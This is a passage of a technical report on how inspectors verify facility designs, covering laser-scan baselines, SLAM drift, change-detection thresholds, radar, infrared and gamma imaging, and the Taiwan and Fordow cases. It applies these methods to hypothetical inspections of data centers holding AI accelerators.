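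All these figures assume that an inspector who opens an altered rack always recognizes it. The IAEA separates the chance of selecting a defective item from the chance of identifying it as defective, and inspectors must do both to detect a change. If they recognized an altered rack only 80 percent of the time, opening 49 racks would give about 90 percent confidence instead of 95. If only one rack were altered, opening all 160 would still give only an 80 percent chance of finding it. If the check cannot tell some altered racks from genuine ones, a larger sample will not help find them.

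For nuclear material, the agency divides the sample among several methods and uses the most precise one on as few items as possible. Inspectors at the example building could likewise compare the labels and layout of all 50 racks with the declaration, then test the hardware in a few of them. The comparison would catch crude substitutions, and the hardware tests would have some chance of catching careful ones.

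The selection also has to be random, and the operator must not learn it early enough to restore the racks that inspectors will open. If inspectors checked every fifth rack, an operator who knew the starting point could alter the racks in between. Inspectors would avoid this by drawing rack numbers at random when they arrive.

Even a perfectly random draw covers only the racks that the operator has declared. If the operator has declared 160 racks, a 161st in a locked storeroom has no number and will never be drawn. To find it, inspectors have to count the racks and search the building for undeclared space.

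## Recording a baseline with laser scans and photographs and finding differences

Once inspectors have chosen what to check, they need a record to compare with the plant on the next visit. For decades, that record consisted mainly of drawings, photographs and notes. A laser scanner can replace some of these with measurements. It records the 3D positions of millions of points on the surfaces around it, which together form a point cloud. Software can then compare a new cloud with an old one.

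### How a scanner measures a room

The simplest kind of scanner sends out a short pulse of laser light and times the reflection. The light covers the distance twice, so if it returns after a time t, the distance to the surface is

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A wall 10 meters away returns the pulse after about 67 billionths of a second. To place the wall to the nearest millimeter (mm), the scanner has to time the pulse to within about 7 trillionths of a second.

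Many surveying scanners use a continuous beam instead. They make its brightness rise and fall in a regular wave and measure how far the returning wave lags behind the outgoing one. At 100 million cycles per second, each wave is 3 meters long. If a surface is 0.75 meters away, the light travels 1.5 meters and returns half a cycle late. Measuring the lag to a thousandth of a cycle gives the distance to within 1.5 mm. Surfaces at 2.25 and 3.75 meters would produce the same half-cycle lag, so the scanner adds a longer wave to tell them apart.

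A spinning mirror sweeps the beam up and down while the scanner turns on its base. Each measured distance and the beam's two angles give the position of one point. The points are farther apart on more distant surfaces. Keitaanniemi, Rönnholm and colleagues (2023) set their scanner to space points 6 mm apart at 10 meters in *Drift analysis and sectional post-processing*, which means 12 mm at 20 meters. A large pipe is easy to recognize at that spacing, but a thin cable may leave only a few scattered points.

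A scanner in one position can measure only the nearest surface in each direction. A tank hides the wall behind it, and pipes in a crowded process room hide each other, so inspectors scan from several positions. Keitaanniemi and colleagues needed 63 scans and three and a half hours to cover about 950 square meters of a Finnish university building and the area in front of it.

Each scan has its own coordinates, with the scanner at the center, so software has to bring them all into one system. Surveyors can help by placing targets that several scans have in common, such as the 24 spheres that Keitaanniemi and colleagues used. Software can also align the scans by their shapes. A common method, called iterative closest point, works as follows:

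1. Start from a rough alignment of the two scans.
2. Pair each point p in the new scan with the closest point q in the old one.
3. Find the rotation R and the shift s that make the sum of the squared distances, Σ |Rp + s − q|², as small as possible.
4. Move the new scan accordingly, pair the points again, and repeat until the sum stops falling.

The rough starting alignment matters because the method can produce a wrong alignment that happens to fit well. This would be a risk in the example building, where the racks in a row are identical and a scan that is off by exactly one rack matches almost as well as a correct one. The software would need a distinctive feature, such as a pillar or a door, to find the right position.

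### From the drawings to a map of changes

In *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*, Jung, Lebrun and colleagues describe how the IAEA uses such scans. They worked at the IAEA and at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which developed the system.

Inspectors first build a reference model of the room as a baseline and compare it with the operator's computer model or engineering drawings. If the operator has no computer model, inspectors can take measurements within the scan, including pipe diameters and distances they couldn't reach with a tape measure. Surveyors use the same approach in tunneling. SKB, the company responsible for Sweden's nuclear waste, laid a scan of a tunnel over the design to compare the planned outline with the real one. It also used scans made before and after the digging to calculate how much rock the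 builders had removed.

Builders rarely follow a drawing to the millimeter, so the first comparison of the scan with the drawing will show many harmless differences. Inspectors need to resolve these once and then use the verified scan instead of the drawing as the reference for later visits. Otherwise, a wall built 3 cm out of place will appear as a change every year.

On a return visit, the inspector scans the area again, and the software aligns the new point cloud with the reference scan. It then calculates how far surfaces have moved and colors the result accordingly. The software highlights everything that has moved farther than a threshold set by the inspector, and it can log the location and size of each change. A person still has to find out what each change is and whether it matters.

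Inspectors can scan from different positions than before, and even use a different model of scanner. Changing positions makes cheating somewhat harder, because an operator who remembers where the scanner stood can't rely on the same blind spots to hide something. However, surfaces that the first scans missed will look new when a later scan captures them, which is one reason Jung and colleagues want the reference model to be as complete as possible.

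The distance calculation can also miss changes. A later version of the JRC's software colors each new point by its distance from the nearest point in the reference. A new tank in the middle of a room will stand out because it is far from any old surface. But a 5 mm steel plate added to a wall will register as a movement of only 5 mm, and a smooth pipe slid along its axis may hardly register at all.

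Removed objects can also go undetected. If the operator takes away a cabinet and the wall behind it is already in the reference scan, every new point will have a close match. To find the missing cabinet, the software has to measure in the other direction, from each old point to the nearest new one. It must also confirm that the laser beam passed through the space where the cabinet stood, because another object might have blocked the view.

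### Choosing the threshold

Suppose that an inspector has a baseline scan and a new scan of the same process room. Random noise in the two scans together causes errors with a standard deviation of 4 mm, or about 2.8 mm from each scan. Imperfect alignment adds another 3 mm, roughly the average error that Keitaanniemi and colleagues reported when they joined their 63 scans. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

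√(4² + 3²) = 5 mm

Since the last visit, the operator has moved a pipe 20 mm toward the scanner. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the inspector sets a threshold of T mm, the software makes two kinds of mistake at these rates:

- chance of flagging an unchanged point = 2 × Φ(−T/5)
- chance of missing a point on the moved pipe = Φ((T − 20)/5)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations. (The second formula leaves out a negligible term.)

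| Threshold | Unchanged points flagged | False flags per million points | Points on the moved pipe missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 32 percent | 317,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 10 mm | 4.6 percent | 45,500 | 2.3 percent |
| 15 mm | 0.3 percent | 2,700 | 16 percent |
| 20 mm | 0.006 percent | 63 | 50 percent |
| 25 mm | less than 0.0001 percent | fewer than 1 | 84 percent |

At a threshold of 10 mm, the inspector can easily spot the moved pipe without investigating each of the 45,500 false flags, because the pipe forms a continuous strip of color while noise scatters the false flags all over the room. Even at 20 mm, when half of its points are missing, the pipe would probably still be recognizable.

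Software can reduce the noise by averaging neighboring points. Averaging 16 points cuts it from 4 mm to 1 mm but leaves the 3 mm alignment error, which shifts all 16 points the same way, so the total error becomes √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 mm. With a threshold of 10 mm, the share of unchanged patches that the software flags falls from 4.6 to 0.16 percent, and the share of the moved pipe that it misses falls from 2.3 to 0.08 percent. Averaging more points helps little, because the alignment error keeps the total above 3 mm. It also blurs small objects. At a spacing of 6 mm, 16 points already cover a patch about 24 mm wide.

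Jung and colleagues' software lets the inspector adjust the threshold while looking at the result. An inspector could start at 50 mm to find new tanks and doorways, then lower it to check the pipes that matter most. Anyone who reports that a room is unchanged should also report the threshold, because at 25 mm the room in this example would look nearly unchanged too.

### Rokkasho, where inspectors could not go back

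The IAEA's project office for the Rokkasho plant asked the JRC to develop the scanner, according to Ehinger and Johnson. A first prototype was ready in 2002. Bean and colleagues report that the system had a range of about 80 meters and could detect displacements of a few millimeters. One scanner stayed at the plant permanently.

Laser scanning suited the plant because inspectors could enter the cells only before the plant started running. Once they had a scan, they could measure pipes and other structures on a computer without going back inside.

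Repeating the scans proved harder because some of the areas were contaminated by 2009. Ehinger and Johnson listed a modified scanner for use in these areas as a "pending need". Inspectors wanted it both to confirm that nothing had changed and to check changes the operator had declared. Strong radiation damages ordinary electronics, and an instrument that picks up contamination may have to stay in the cell. Ehinger and Johnson suggest that permanent viewing equipment inside the cells would also help.

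A baseline scan can be used to check the operator's drawings, but it cannot reveal a later change without a second scan to compare it with. Ehinger and Johnson had seen a related problem at Japan's older plant at Tokai, and concluded that every initial design check needs either continuity of knowledge afterward or some way to repeat the check throughout the plant's life. Inspectors at Rokkasho tried hard to maintain continuity of knowledge but did not always succeed.

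### Onkalo, where the baseline keeps growing

Onkalo is a network of tunnels more than 400 meters underground in southwestern Finland, where the company Posiva plans to dispose of spent nuclear fuel. Inspectors can walk through the tunnels, so they can repeat their scans. The difficulty is that the builders keep adding tunnels and sometimes have to change the design when the rock is not as they expected.

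*A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors have used laser scanning there since 2014. After the builders excavate a section of tunnel, inspectors scan it with a high-precision scanner that stands still during each scan, and add the result to a 3D model. To re-verify the tunnels later, they scan them with a mobile scanner and compare the results with that model.

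*Sensor Tracking and Mapping (STeAM)* (Sanchez Belenguer, Taddei and colleagues, 2018) describes the JRC's mobile scanner, which fits in a backpack and has a spinning laser that makes 12 scans per second, a motion sensor and a panoramic camera. The inspector carries a tablet that shows surfaces matching the reference in green and changed ones in red. In one example, the tunnel walls are green and a fire door that the builders added after the reference scan is red. The software can also remove people who walk through the scene, because anything that occupies a spot in one scan and is gone in the next must have been moving.

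Scanning while walking is much faster than scanning from fixed positions. The JRC's Erik Wolfart, quoted in LIDAR Magazine in 2015, said that an inspection with fixed scanners had taken eight inspectors a week and that two people with the backpack would need one day. If the week had five working days, the work would fall from 40 person-days to 2. The backpack figure was a forecast, and the article's author was a sales director at the company that made the backpack's laser sensor. However, Keitaanniemi and colleagues measured a similar difference in their university building, where a slow walk with a handheld scanner took ten minutes and the fixed scans took three and a half hours.

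The time saved makes frequent visits more practical. In a report for Finland's nuclear regulator, *Geophysical methods to detect tunnelling at a geological repository site*, Heikkinen (2021) expects that a repository might need three to six design verifications a year. By Wolfart's figures, six visits would take 240 person-days with fixed scanners and 12 with the backpack.

The backpack is less accurate. Euronews (2018) quotes a JRC researcher as saying that it makes half a million measurements per second with an accuracy of 2 cm. If that corresponds to a standard deviation of 20 mm, an inspector who wants to flag only 4.6 percent of unchanged points has to set the threshold at 40 mm. The software would then miss 84 percent of the points on the pipe that moved by 20 mm. It would easily detect a fire door or a new side tunnel, the kinds of change that matter most at Onkalo.

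Almost all of the error in such a comparison comes from the mobile scanner. If the mobile scanner is accurate to 20 mm and the reference to 3 mm, the combined error is √(20² + 3²), or 20.2 mm, so a less precise reference would do nearly as well for the walk-through. Inspectors still need the careful scans to check the drawings, and to make a precise comparison if they later bring back a fixed scanner to examine something suspicious. They also cannot always replace a poor reference with a better one, because Posiva will eventually fill the disposal tunnels, after which nobody can rescan them.

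### How drift creates changes that are not there

A mobile scanner has to determine its own position, and satellite positioning does not work underground. It therefore aligns each scan with the previous ones and builds a map as it moves, a technique called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). Each alignment has a small error that carries over into the next, and the accumulated error is called drift.

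A ten-minute walk at 12 scans per second involves 7,200 alignments. If each were off by a hundredth of a millimeter in the same direction, the end of the route would be 72 mm out of place. Small errors in direction have a larger effect. An error of a tenth of a degree at the start of a 100-meter corridor moves the far end by about 17 cm.

Drift is easy to overlook because each room in the map still has the right shape and size, but it produces false differences when the software compares the map with a reference. If a stretch of corridor has drifted by 10 cm in the map, the software will mark its walls red at any threshold below 10 cm, even though nobody has touched them. Keitaanniemi and colleagues warn of this problem when one of the two clouds comes from a mobile scanner.

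In their own test, the drift reached 10.6 cm. It was mostly vertical and greatest around the middle of the route. They also cite a survey of an underground mine in which the error exceeded a meter on a one-kilometer loop. The causes they list include passing vehicles, doors opened or closed during the scan, and routes that end somewhere other than where they began. Places with few distinctive features are also difficult. A long, smooth tunnel has the same cross-section everywhere, so a scan fits equally well at different positions along it. In 2026, researchers were testing whether the brightness of the reflected light could provide the missing landmarks.

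One remedy is to walk in loops. When the software recognizes a place it has already mapped, it can measure how far apart the two versions are and spread the correction over the whole route. During re-verification, it can also align every new scan directly with the reference, so errors do not build up from one scan to the next. The backpack does this when it checks for changes, according to the 2018 report by Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues. Aligning scans this way works only if enough of the surroundings are unchanged, which is a reasonable assumption in a rock tunnel.

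Keitaanniemi and colleagues corrected their map afterward by cutting it into sections and fitting each section to a few small patches of the accurate fixed scan, which reduced the error from 10.6 cm to 0.2 cm. The best results came from sections of about 30 seconds and a method that could bend the map as well as shift it.

That kind of correction could hide changes from safeguards inspectors, because if one of the patches covers something the operator has moved, the software may bend the new map to match the old one. Some patches in the university building were on furniture, which was fine for a test but would be a poor choice in a plant whose operator might be cheating. Inspectors could use patches on load-bearing walls instead, or install their own targets and seal them in place.

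Drift also looks different from most real changes. It shifts everything in one part of the building by about the same amount, while an operator who moves a pipe changes its distance from the wall next to it. When a pipe shows up in red, an inspector can measure that distance in both scans. If the distance has not changed, drift is the likely explanation, although a change that moves a whole room's contents together would need a closer look with a fixed scanner.

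### Photographs as a baseline

Photographs are cheaper than scans, and the IAEA has many more of them from the past. In 2009, inspectors often compared old prints with current photographs by eye. Bean and colleagues describe Idaho National Laboratory's Change Detection System, which instead aligns two digital images and picks out the differences. Inspectors can also scan old Polaroid prints and compare them with new pictures on a laptop, so the baseline can go back to visits made before digital cameras.

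Photographs can produce false changes too. If the camera moves between visits, nearby objects shift more in the picture than distant ones. Suppose a pipe is 2 meters from the camera and the wall behind it is 4 meters away. If the inspector stands 10 cm to one side of the earlier position and the software lines up the two pictures by the wall, the pipe will appear to have moved by 5 cm. Inspectors can limit this error by marking where the camera stood.

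A single photograph also lacks a reliable scale. Geo Week News reports that the Finnish power company Fortum began using panoramic photographs and video in radiation areas in 2015. This cut the time needed on site from tens of hours of scanning to a few hours and lowered the staff's radiation dose, but the company could not measure distances everywhere in the images.

Photographs record labels, colors and switch positions, which a plain point cloud leaves out. The JRC's backpack collects both and links each panoramic image to the place where the camera took it. In the example building, any scan would show an added rack, but it would miss faster accelerators installed behind the same front panel because the rack's shape would not change. A photograph might at least capture a different label. Photographs would also be better for detecting optical fibers, which are only a few millimeters thick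 and can easily fall between the points of a scan.

### Robots and automatic comparison

Quiter, Balan and colleagues (2024), in *The Inventory Verification through Detectors on Robotics Inspection Platforms (IV-DRIP) Project*, report that the number of facilities under inspection grew by 12 percent during the 2010s, while the time inspectors spent in the field grew by only 0.4 percent. Their project at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory aims to give some of the simpler work to Spot, a four-legged robot that carries a laser scanner, a camera and a radiation detector.

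People move carts, boxes and chairs all the time, and an automatic comparison with the drawings would flag every one of them. To address this, Quiter and colleagues use a neural network to label the parts of each camera image, and software sorts them into categories such as walls, doors, movable objects and immovable objects. The software adds the labels to the 3D map, produces a floor plan and lays it over the official one. In their published example, the two plans agreed. This shows that the steps can work together, but not how reliably they would find a wall that someone had moved.

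Software that ignores movable objects can miss undeclared equipment that is movable. This may be acceptable when inspectors are checking walls and doorways. But nearly everything that matters in a data center can be rolled in on a pallet, so inspectors there would also have to look at the objects that the software filters out.

Quiter and colleagues also question whether exact repetition is an advantage of robots. They would rather have a robot vary its measurements, as a human inspector would, because an operator who knows where the robot will stop can arrange things to look right from that position. The same reasoning supports changing a laser scanner's positions between visits.

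Much of the other work is still experimental. *Exploring the Future of Robotic Applications for IAEA Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, Finker and colleagues, 2024) describes a robotics challenge that the IAEA held in 2017, which ended with a weeklong demonstration of twelve prototypes in Australia. At Onkalo, the European Commission and Posiva have tested a legged robot made by ANYbotics. According to the company, the trial was partly meant to find out how far the robot could travel in the tunnels, and the robot's tasks were visual and radiation monitoring, not comparing the tunnels with their design. The Joint Research Centre is testing AI on cameras and laser scanners for safeguards, and the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) describes the agency as exploring possible uses. Software already maps changes at Onkalo, but inspectors still decide what the changes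 mean.

### Equipment and training

In 2009 few IAEA inspectors could have used a laser scanner. Bean and colleagues found that the agency owned three of the JRC's systems, all of the original design, one of which stayed at Rokkasho. They estimated that about 40 of the agency's roughly 250 designated inspectors had trained on the system and that perhaps 30 of these, or about 12 percent of the total, still worked for the agency.

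*New Tools for Facility Change Detection through 3D-Sensing for IAEA Safeguards* (Hall and Duchene, 2015) reported that inspectors used the system only in limited circumstances because it was cumbersome and too expensive. By 2018, both IAEA and Euratom inspectors were using the backpack. *3D technologies for Nuclear Safeguards applications* (Sequeira, Lavietes et al., 2018) noted that 3D scanners were becoming smaller, faster and cheaper, and predicted that this would lead to wider use.

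The IAEA does not appear to have published a newer count of scanners or trained inspectors. The 2025 paper on Onkalo has nineteen authors, eight of them IAEA staff, so the agency still has people who work with the technology. But scanning has probably not become routine at most plants. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes inspectors as relying on visual observation, simple length measurements and satellite images, and only "sometimes" on equipment that can detect modifications.

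An inspectorate for data centers could start in a better position because it could buy standard laser scanners, which construction companies now use widely. It would still have to train people to recognize drift, choose thresholds and decide which differences are worth pursuing. Laser scanners record only the surfaces in view, so nuclear inspectors also have ground-penetrating radar and infrared cameras. Researchers have also combined laser scanners with gamma-ray imaging to look for radioactive material inside pipes.

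## Looking for pipes, rooms and equipment that a scan cannot see

A laser scan or photograph of a concrete wall looks the same whether or not the wall contains a pipe, so an operator with something to hide has good reason to put it inside a wall, under a floor or behind a partition. Jung and colleagues describe three portable tools that the IAEA has authorized for further checks: ground-penetrating radar, infrared cameras and X-ray fluorescence.

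### Radar and sound in concrete

A ground-penetrating radar sends short pulses of radio waves into a floor, a wall or the ground. Part of each pulse bounces back wherever the electrical properties change, for example at a metal pipe or the edge of an empty space. If the echo returns after a time t, the depth is

d = c × t / (2 × √ε)

where c is the speed of light and ε, the dielectric constant, describes how much the material slows the waves. With ε = 10, a typical value for concrete, an echo after 4.2 billionths of a second comes from a depth of 20 cm. If the concrete is damp and ε is really 12, the same echo comes from 18 cm.

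Jung and colleagues put the reach of ground-penetrating radar at up to 15 meters in dry sand, granite or concrete, but sometimes less than 1 meter in wet clay. Low frequencies reach deepest but give blurred images. Inspectors need high frequencies to find a pipe in a wall, and these have a much shorter reach.

*Cleareye In-Ground and In-Concrete DIV Inspections* (Braatz, Jones and colleagues, 2012) reports tests of how deep radar can detect objects in concrete. A team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, built three concrete walls with steel pipes inside. In ordinary concrete, the laboratory's experimental radar located pipes 7 cm across at depths of up to 30 cm, and pipes 3 cm across at up to 20 cm. It also found air pockets at 25 cm. A grid of reinforcing bars near the surface cut the reach to 20 cm. A commercial radar gave clear images only down to 10 cm.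 The team knew where the pipes were, so an inspector searching an unfamiliar wall would probably do worse.

The third wall contained high-density concrete, which has grains of iron ore or steel in it. The grains conduct electricity and block radio waves, so the radar showed nothing. Because builders use this concrete for radiation shielding, radar may fail in some of the walls that matter most.

Sound does pass through dense concrete. Braatz and colleagues held a transmitter and a receiver side by side against the third wall, which was 30 cm thick, and timed the echo from the far side. Sound travels through this concrete at about 3.4 km per second, so the echo should arrive after about 210 millionths of a second, including about 30 for delays in the equipment. Where the wall was solid, it arrived after 218. A pipe at any of three depths blocked that echo. The method detected the pipes but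 did not produce an image of them.

### Searching under the ground

The same team buried objects in sand in Washington State and looked for them with three radars: the laboratory's own, at 200–400 MHz, and two commercial models centered on 400 and 100 MHz.

| Buried object | Laboratory radar | 400 MHz radar | 100 MHz radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal plate, 1.2 m deep | Found | Found | Found |
| Metal barrel, 2 m deep | Found only with the antenna on the ground | Found, faintly | Found |
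| Metal barrel, 3 m deep | Found only with the antenna on the ground | Found after extra processing | Missed |
| Empty plastic pipe, 1.5 m deep | Missed | Found | Found |
| Plastic barrel, 1.5 m deep | Found | Missed, possibly through a testing error | Found |
| Concrete barrel, 1.5 m deep | Found in 2010, missed in 2011 | Missed | Missed |

No single radar found every object, but together they found them all. Braatz and colleagues suggest that the laboratory radar missed the plastic pipe because air reflects too little, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since both commercial radars found the pipe. Braatz and colleagues think the concrete barrel disappeared because it had slowly absorbed moisture until it resembled the sand around it. If so, a buried concrete structure could become harder to find over time.

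Water absorbs the signal. The skin depth, δ, is the depth at which a radio wave has fallen to 37 percent of its original strength. An echo from depth d travels that distance twice, so absorption alone reduces it to a fraction e^(−2d/δ) of its original strength. At 100 MHz, Braatz and colleagues give skin depths of about 15 meters for dry Arizona sand and 2 meters for the same sand with 5 percent moisture. For an object 3 meters down, the fraction is 67 percent in the dry sand and 5 percent in the damp sand.

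Bean and colleagues reported in a 2009 review that the IAEA had limited experience with radar, mainly in countries that had accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

### Warm pipes and unexpected metals

An infrared camera records the heat that surfaces radiate. A hot pipe inside a wall warms the wall's surface and shows up as a stripe in the image, even though the camera cannot see into the wall. According to Jung and colleagues, the IAEA's camera can distinguish temperatures 0.1 K (0.1°C) apart. Its absolute readings are accurate only to about 2 percent, but an inspector needs only the temperature difference to find a stripe.

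The camera can also reveal how a building is put together. Jung and colleagues show an image from the end of a sunny afternoon in which slabs and walls stand out because they warmed differently. A bricked-up doorway might show up the same way. Insulation weakens the temperature contrast, and a pipe at room temperature shows none, so an operator could hide pipes from the camera by shutting a process down and letting it cool before the visit.

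X-ray fluorescence shows what an object is made of. A handheld device shines X-rays on the metal, and each element in it emits X-rays at its own energies, about 8.0 keV for copper and 8.6 keV for zinc. The device can identify most alloys within seconds. This is useful because some nuclear equipment, such as the rotors of enrichment centrifuges, requires unusual alloys.

In a test on a brass reference sample, the measurement gave 63.7 percent copper and 37.5 percent zinc, against true values of 59 and 40. That is close enough to recognize brass, but the nickel reading was nearly ten times too high, at 0.24 percent instead of 0.025, so an inspector should not rely on such readings for trace elements. The method analyzes only the surface, so plating or thick paint could make the reading misleading.

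### Gamma rays from inside a pipe

Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and many of these rays pass through pipe walls. A gamma-ray imager can therefore show which of several identical pipes contains uranium. Ordinary lenses cannot focus gamma rays, so imagers find the rays' direction in other ways.

One way is to put a plate with a pattern of holes, called a coded aperture, in front of the detector. The plate casts a shadow whose position depends on where the rays come from. Compton imaging, the other main method, uses rays that bounce off an electron inside the detector before it absorbs them. If a ray has energy E₁ before the bounce and E₂ after it, both in keV, it turned through an angle θ given by

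cos θ = 1 − 511 × (1/E₂ − 1/E₁)

The source must lie somewhere on a cone with that angle, and the cones from many rays cross at the source. Ziock, Daughhetee and colleagues (2023), in *2023 Annual Report*, put the resolution of Compton images at about 20 degrees. At 5 meters, that is a blur nearly 2 meters wide, which could cover a whole row of pipes. Coded apertures give sharper images.

A gamma image on its own shows direction but not distance, so a bright spot could come from a pipe or from something behind it. Combining the image with a laser model helps inspectors decide which. Distance also affects estimates of quantity, because the radiation reaching the detector falls with the square of the distance. If a uranium deposit is 2 meters away and the inspector assumes 4, the estimate will be four times too high.

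Measuring from a second position helps, but it can make sources seem to appear where there are none. With two real sources, the two lines of sight from one position cross the two from the other at up to four points, only two of which are real sources. Measuring from more positions resolves the ambiguity. Hecla, Knecht and colleagues, in *Polaris-LAMP*, describe an imager that measures continuously as it moves through a room. Ziock and colleagues instead plan to map the room in a quick survey and then take long measurements from a few fixed points, during which inspectors are free to do other work.

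Tests have moved from the laboratory into real plants. By 2009, according to Bean and colleagues, researchers had located a radioactive source hidden in piping in a laboratory. An early prototype imager weighed about 100 kg with its cart and needed fresh coolant every few days. *A Mechanically-Cooled, Highly-Portable, HPGe-Based, Coded-Aperture Gamma-Ray Imager* describes a successor that weighs about 25 kg, stands on a tripod and cools itself. Researchers then used a portable imager with a laser scanner in a working facility that held uranium at several enrichment levels. Their software produced a 3D model with the radioactive sources marked, according to *Combining Measurements with Three-Dimensional Laser Scanning System and Coded Aperture Gamma-Ray Imaging* (2011).

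More recently, *3D Source Reconstruction Using Coded-Aperture Gamma-Ray Imaging* (Laminack et al., 2023) reported measuring the mass of material left inside equipment to within a few percent. The IAEA's immediate needs are simpler. It told Ziock and colleagues that it mainly wanted to be sure each gamma-ray measurement belonged to the right object.

Gamma-ray imaging does not work through thick metal. One centimeter of steel stops about 70 percent of the main gamma rays from uranium-235, and 5 cm stops more than 99 percent. The imager also cannot detect a new bypass pipe that has never carried nuclear material, because the pipe emits no gamma rays. Once the operator has used the pipe, some material usually stays behind, so the imager may reveal a past diversion even when the pipe is no longer in use.

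### Watching equipment run

Inspectors can also learn about hidden parts from how equipment behaves. Suppose the drawings show a tank with straight sides and a cross-section of 1 square meter. If the operator adds 100 liters of water, the level should rise by 10 cm. If it rises by 12.5 cm, the cross-section at that height is only 0.8 square meters, and something inside the tank is taking up a fifth of the space. If it rises by only 8 cm, the tank is wider than declared or some of the water has gone elsewhere, perhaps into a second vessel. This is one reason inspectors took part in the vessel calibrations at Rokkasho.

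Inspectors can similarly check for hidden pipes by measuring liquid as it moves between tanks. If 100 liters leave one tank and only 90 reach the next, they should look for a branch in the pipe, although a leak, a faulty gauge or liquid left in the line could also explain the loss.

Such checks are strong evidence that a system can do what its owner declared, but weaker evidence that it can do nothing else. If the operator closes the valve on a secret branch before the test, all 100 liters will still arrive. Inspectors can make this harder by repeating the test under different conditions, or by watching normal operation for longer than the operator can tolerate leaving the branch unused.

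### The exit port at the Taiwan Research Reactor

In early 1977, an inspector found an undeclared exit port at a declared facility, the Taiwan Research Reactor. The port led out of the pond where operators stored used fuel, and safeguards did not cover it, so someone could have removed fuel rods without the IAEA's knowledge. Canada had supplied the reactor, which was the same model as the one that produced plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test.

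The evidence comes from a US diplomatic cable of March 1977, summarized in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007). The State Department removed the name of the person who described the discovery, but Burr thinks it was most likely an IAEA inspector. The agency's inspectors blamed Taiwan's lack of cooperation, and at that point had found no sign of diverted fuel. *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007) adds that Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to conceal the port.

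The port may have been there since the reactor opened. If so, it was left out of the declaration rather than added later, so inspectors could find it only by checking every possible way out against the list of declared ones.

Even without proof of diversion, the discovery led the United States to demand within weeks that Taiwan suspend the reactor and give up its plutonium. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo accepted the basic US demands in April. The IAEA installed more cameras at the reactor and examined its used fuel, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997).

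People who work in a building may know about rooms that instruments have missed. In 1988, US officials visited the same institute and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling radioactive material. The institute's deputy director had disappeared while on vacation shortly before the visit. Burr links the disappearance to the CIA's recruitment of agents inside Taiwan's nuclear program.

### In a building full of computers

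Gamma imaging would be useless for finding hidden accelerators, because a chip emits nothing as distinctive as the radiation from uranium. It gives off heat and radio noise, but so do ordinary servers. X-ray fluorescence would not help much either, because slow and fast accelerators contain many of the same metals, and the device would mostly analyze the lid or cooling plate on top of the chip.

Radar and infrared cameras detect differences in materials and temperature, so they remain useful. Suppose that the owner of the example building has hidden eight racks behind a corridor wall, in a room 12 K warmer than the corridor. In a steady state, the wall's surface on the corridor side is warmer than the corridor air by

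12 K × Rₛ / R

where R is the total resistance to heat flow between the room and the corridor, and Rₛ is the part due to the thin layer of air along the corridor side. With 20 cm of bare concrete, typical values are 0.39 and 0.13 (in m²K/W), so the surface is 4 K warmer and the camera shows it easily. Adding 10 cm of foam raises R to about 3.25 and reduces the difference to 0.5 K. The camera can still register that, but sunlight or a nearby air vent could cause as much.

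The owner could also cool the hidden room to the temperature of the corridor, so that the wall would not stand out in a thermal image. But eight racks produce 1 MW of heat, which has to leave the room somehow. Inspectors would do better to follow each warm-water pipe and air duct through the building to see where it leads. Thermal images from the air can help check the cooling equipment outside.

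The eight racks also need electricity. At 400 volts, 1 MW requires more than 1,400 amperes, even with a three-phase supply, and therefore several thick copper cables. Inspectors can look for these under a raised floor by lifting the panels, and radar has a good chance of finding them in a solid slab. *Ground Penetrating Radar*, from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, lists cables under concrete among the method's common targets. Telling an undeclared cable from the legitimate ones is harder, and inspectors need accurate drawings to do it.

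Optical fiber is much harder to detect. A thin fiber cable may contain no metal, and the radar that Braatz and colleagues tested in concrete could not resolve details smaller than about 1.7 cm. Radar might find the duct around the fiber, but if the owner pulls another fiber through a duct that is already on the drawings, the radar image will hardly change.

Inspectors need no special instruments to check how a system functions. For example, they could ask the operator to idle every declared rack on one cooling loop for an hour. Once the racks have cooled, if the water still comes back much warmer than it went in, something else on the loop is producing heat.

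## Timing visits: the Fordow case and the arithmetic of detection

Even the best scanner will miss a change that an operator makes after one visit and reverses before the next, so an inspectorate has to decide how often to visit and how much warning to give. At Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant, inspectors caught an undeclared change because they came back without notice five days later.

### Fordow, January 2023

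An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. One centrifuge achieves little, so the operator pipes many together into a cascade, in which gas enriched by one group of machines feeds the next. The same machines can make a large amount of slightly enriched uranium or a small amount of highly enriched uranium, depending on how the operator connects them.

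Fordow, the plant near Qom that Iran revealed in 2009, had two cascades of 166 centrifuges each that Iran had originally run separately. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), Iran declared in November 2022 that it could also run them as one interconnected set. On November 22, inspectors confirmed that Iran was using the set to turn uranium enriched up to 5 percent into uranium enriched up to 60 percent. Three days later, the agency told Iran that it would check the plant more often and more intensively. Events then moved quickly:

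- **January 16, 2023:** Inspectors made an unannounced inspection. Later that day, by its own account, Iran connected the two cascades in a different way.
- **January 21:** At the next unannounced inspection, inspectors found that the connection differed substantially from the declared one.
- **January 23:** The agency wrote to Iran that its failure to declare the change in advance was inconsistent with Article 45 of its safeguards agreement.
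- **January 25:** Iran supplied an updated questionnaire, and the agency carried out a DIE and a DIV.

A count of the equipment would have missed this change. The cascades at Fordow had the same 332 centrifuges before and after, and Iran was still enriching uranium from 5 percent to 60 percent. Only the connection between existing machines was new, so inspectors had to look at the pipes to find it. They had some reason to look there because the agency had already reported that one cascade had modified pipework, which would make that cascade easier to reconfigure.

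The timing does not show why Iran waited until the inspection was over. Iran may simply have wanted to keep the work out of the inspectors' way, but an operator hiding a change would choose the same moment.

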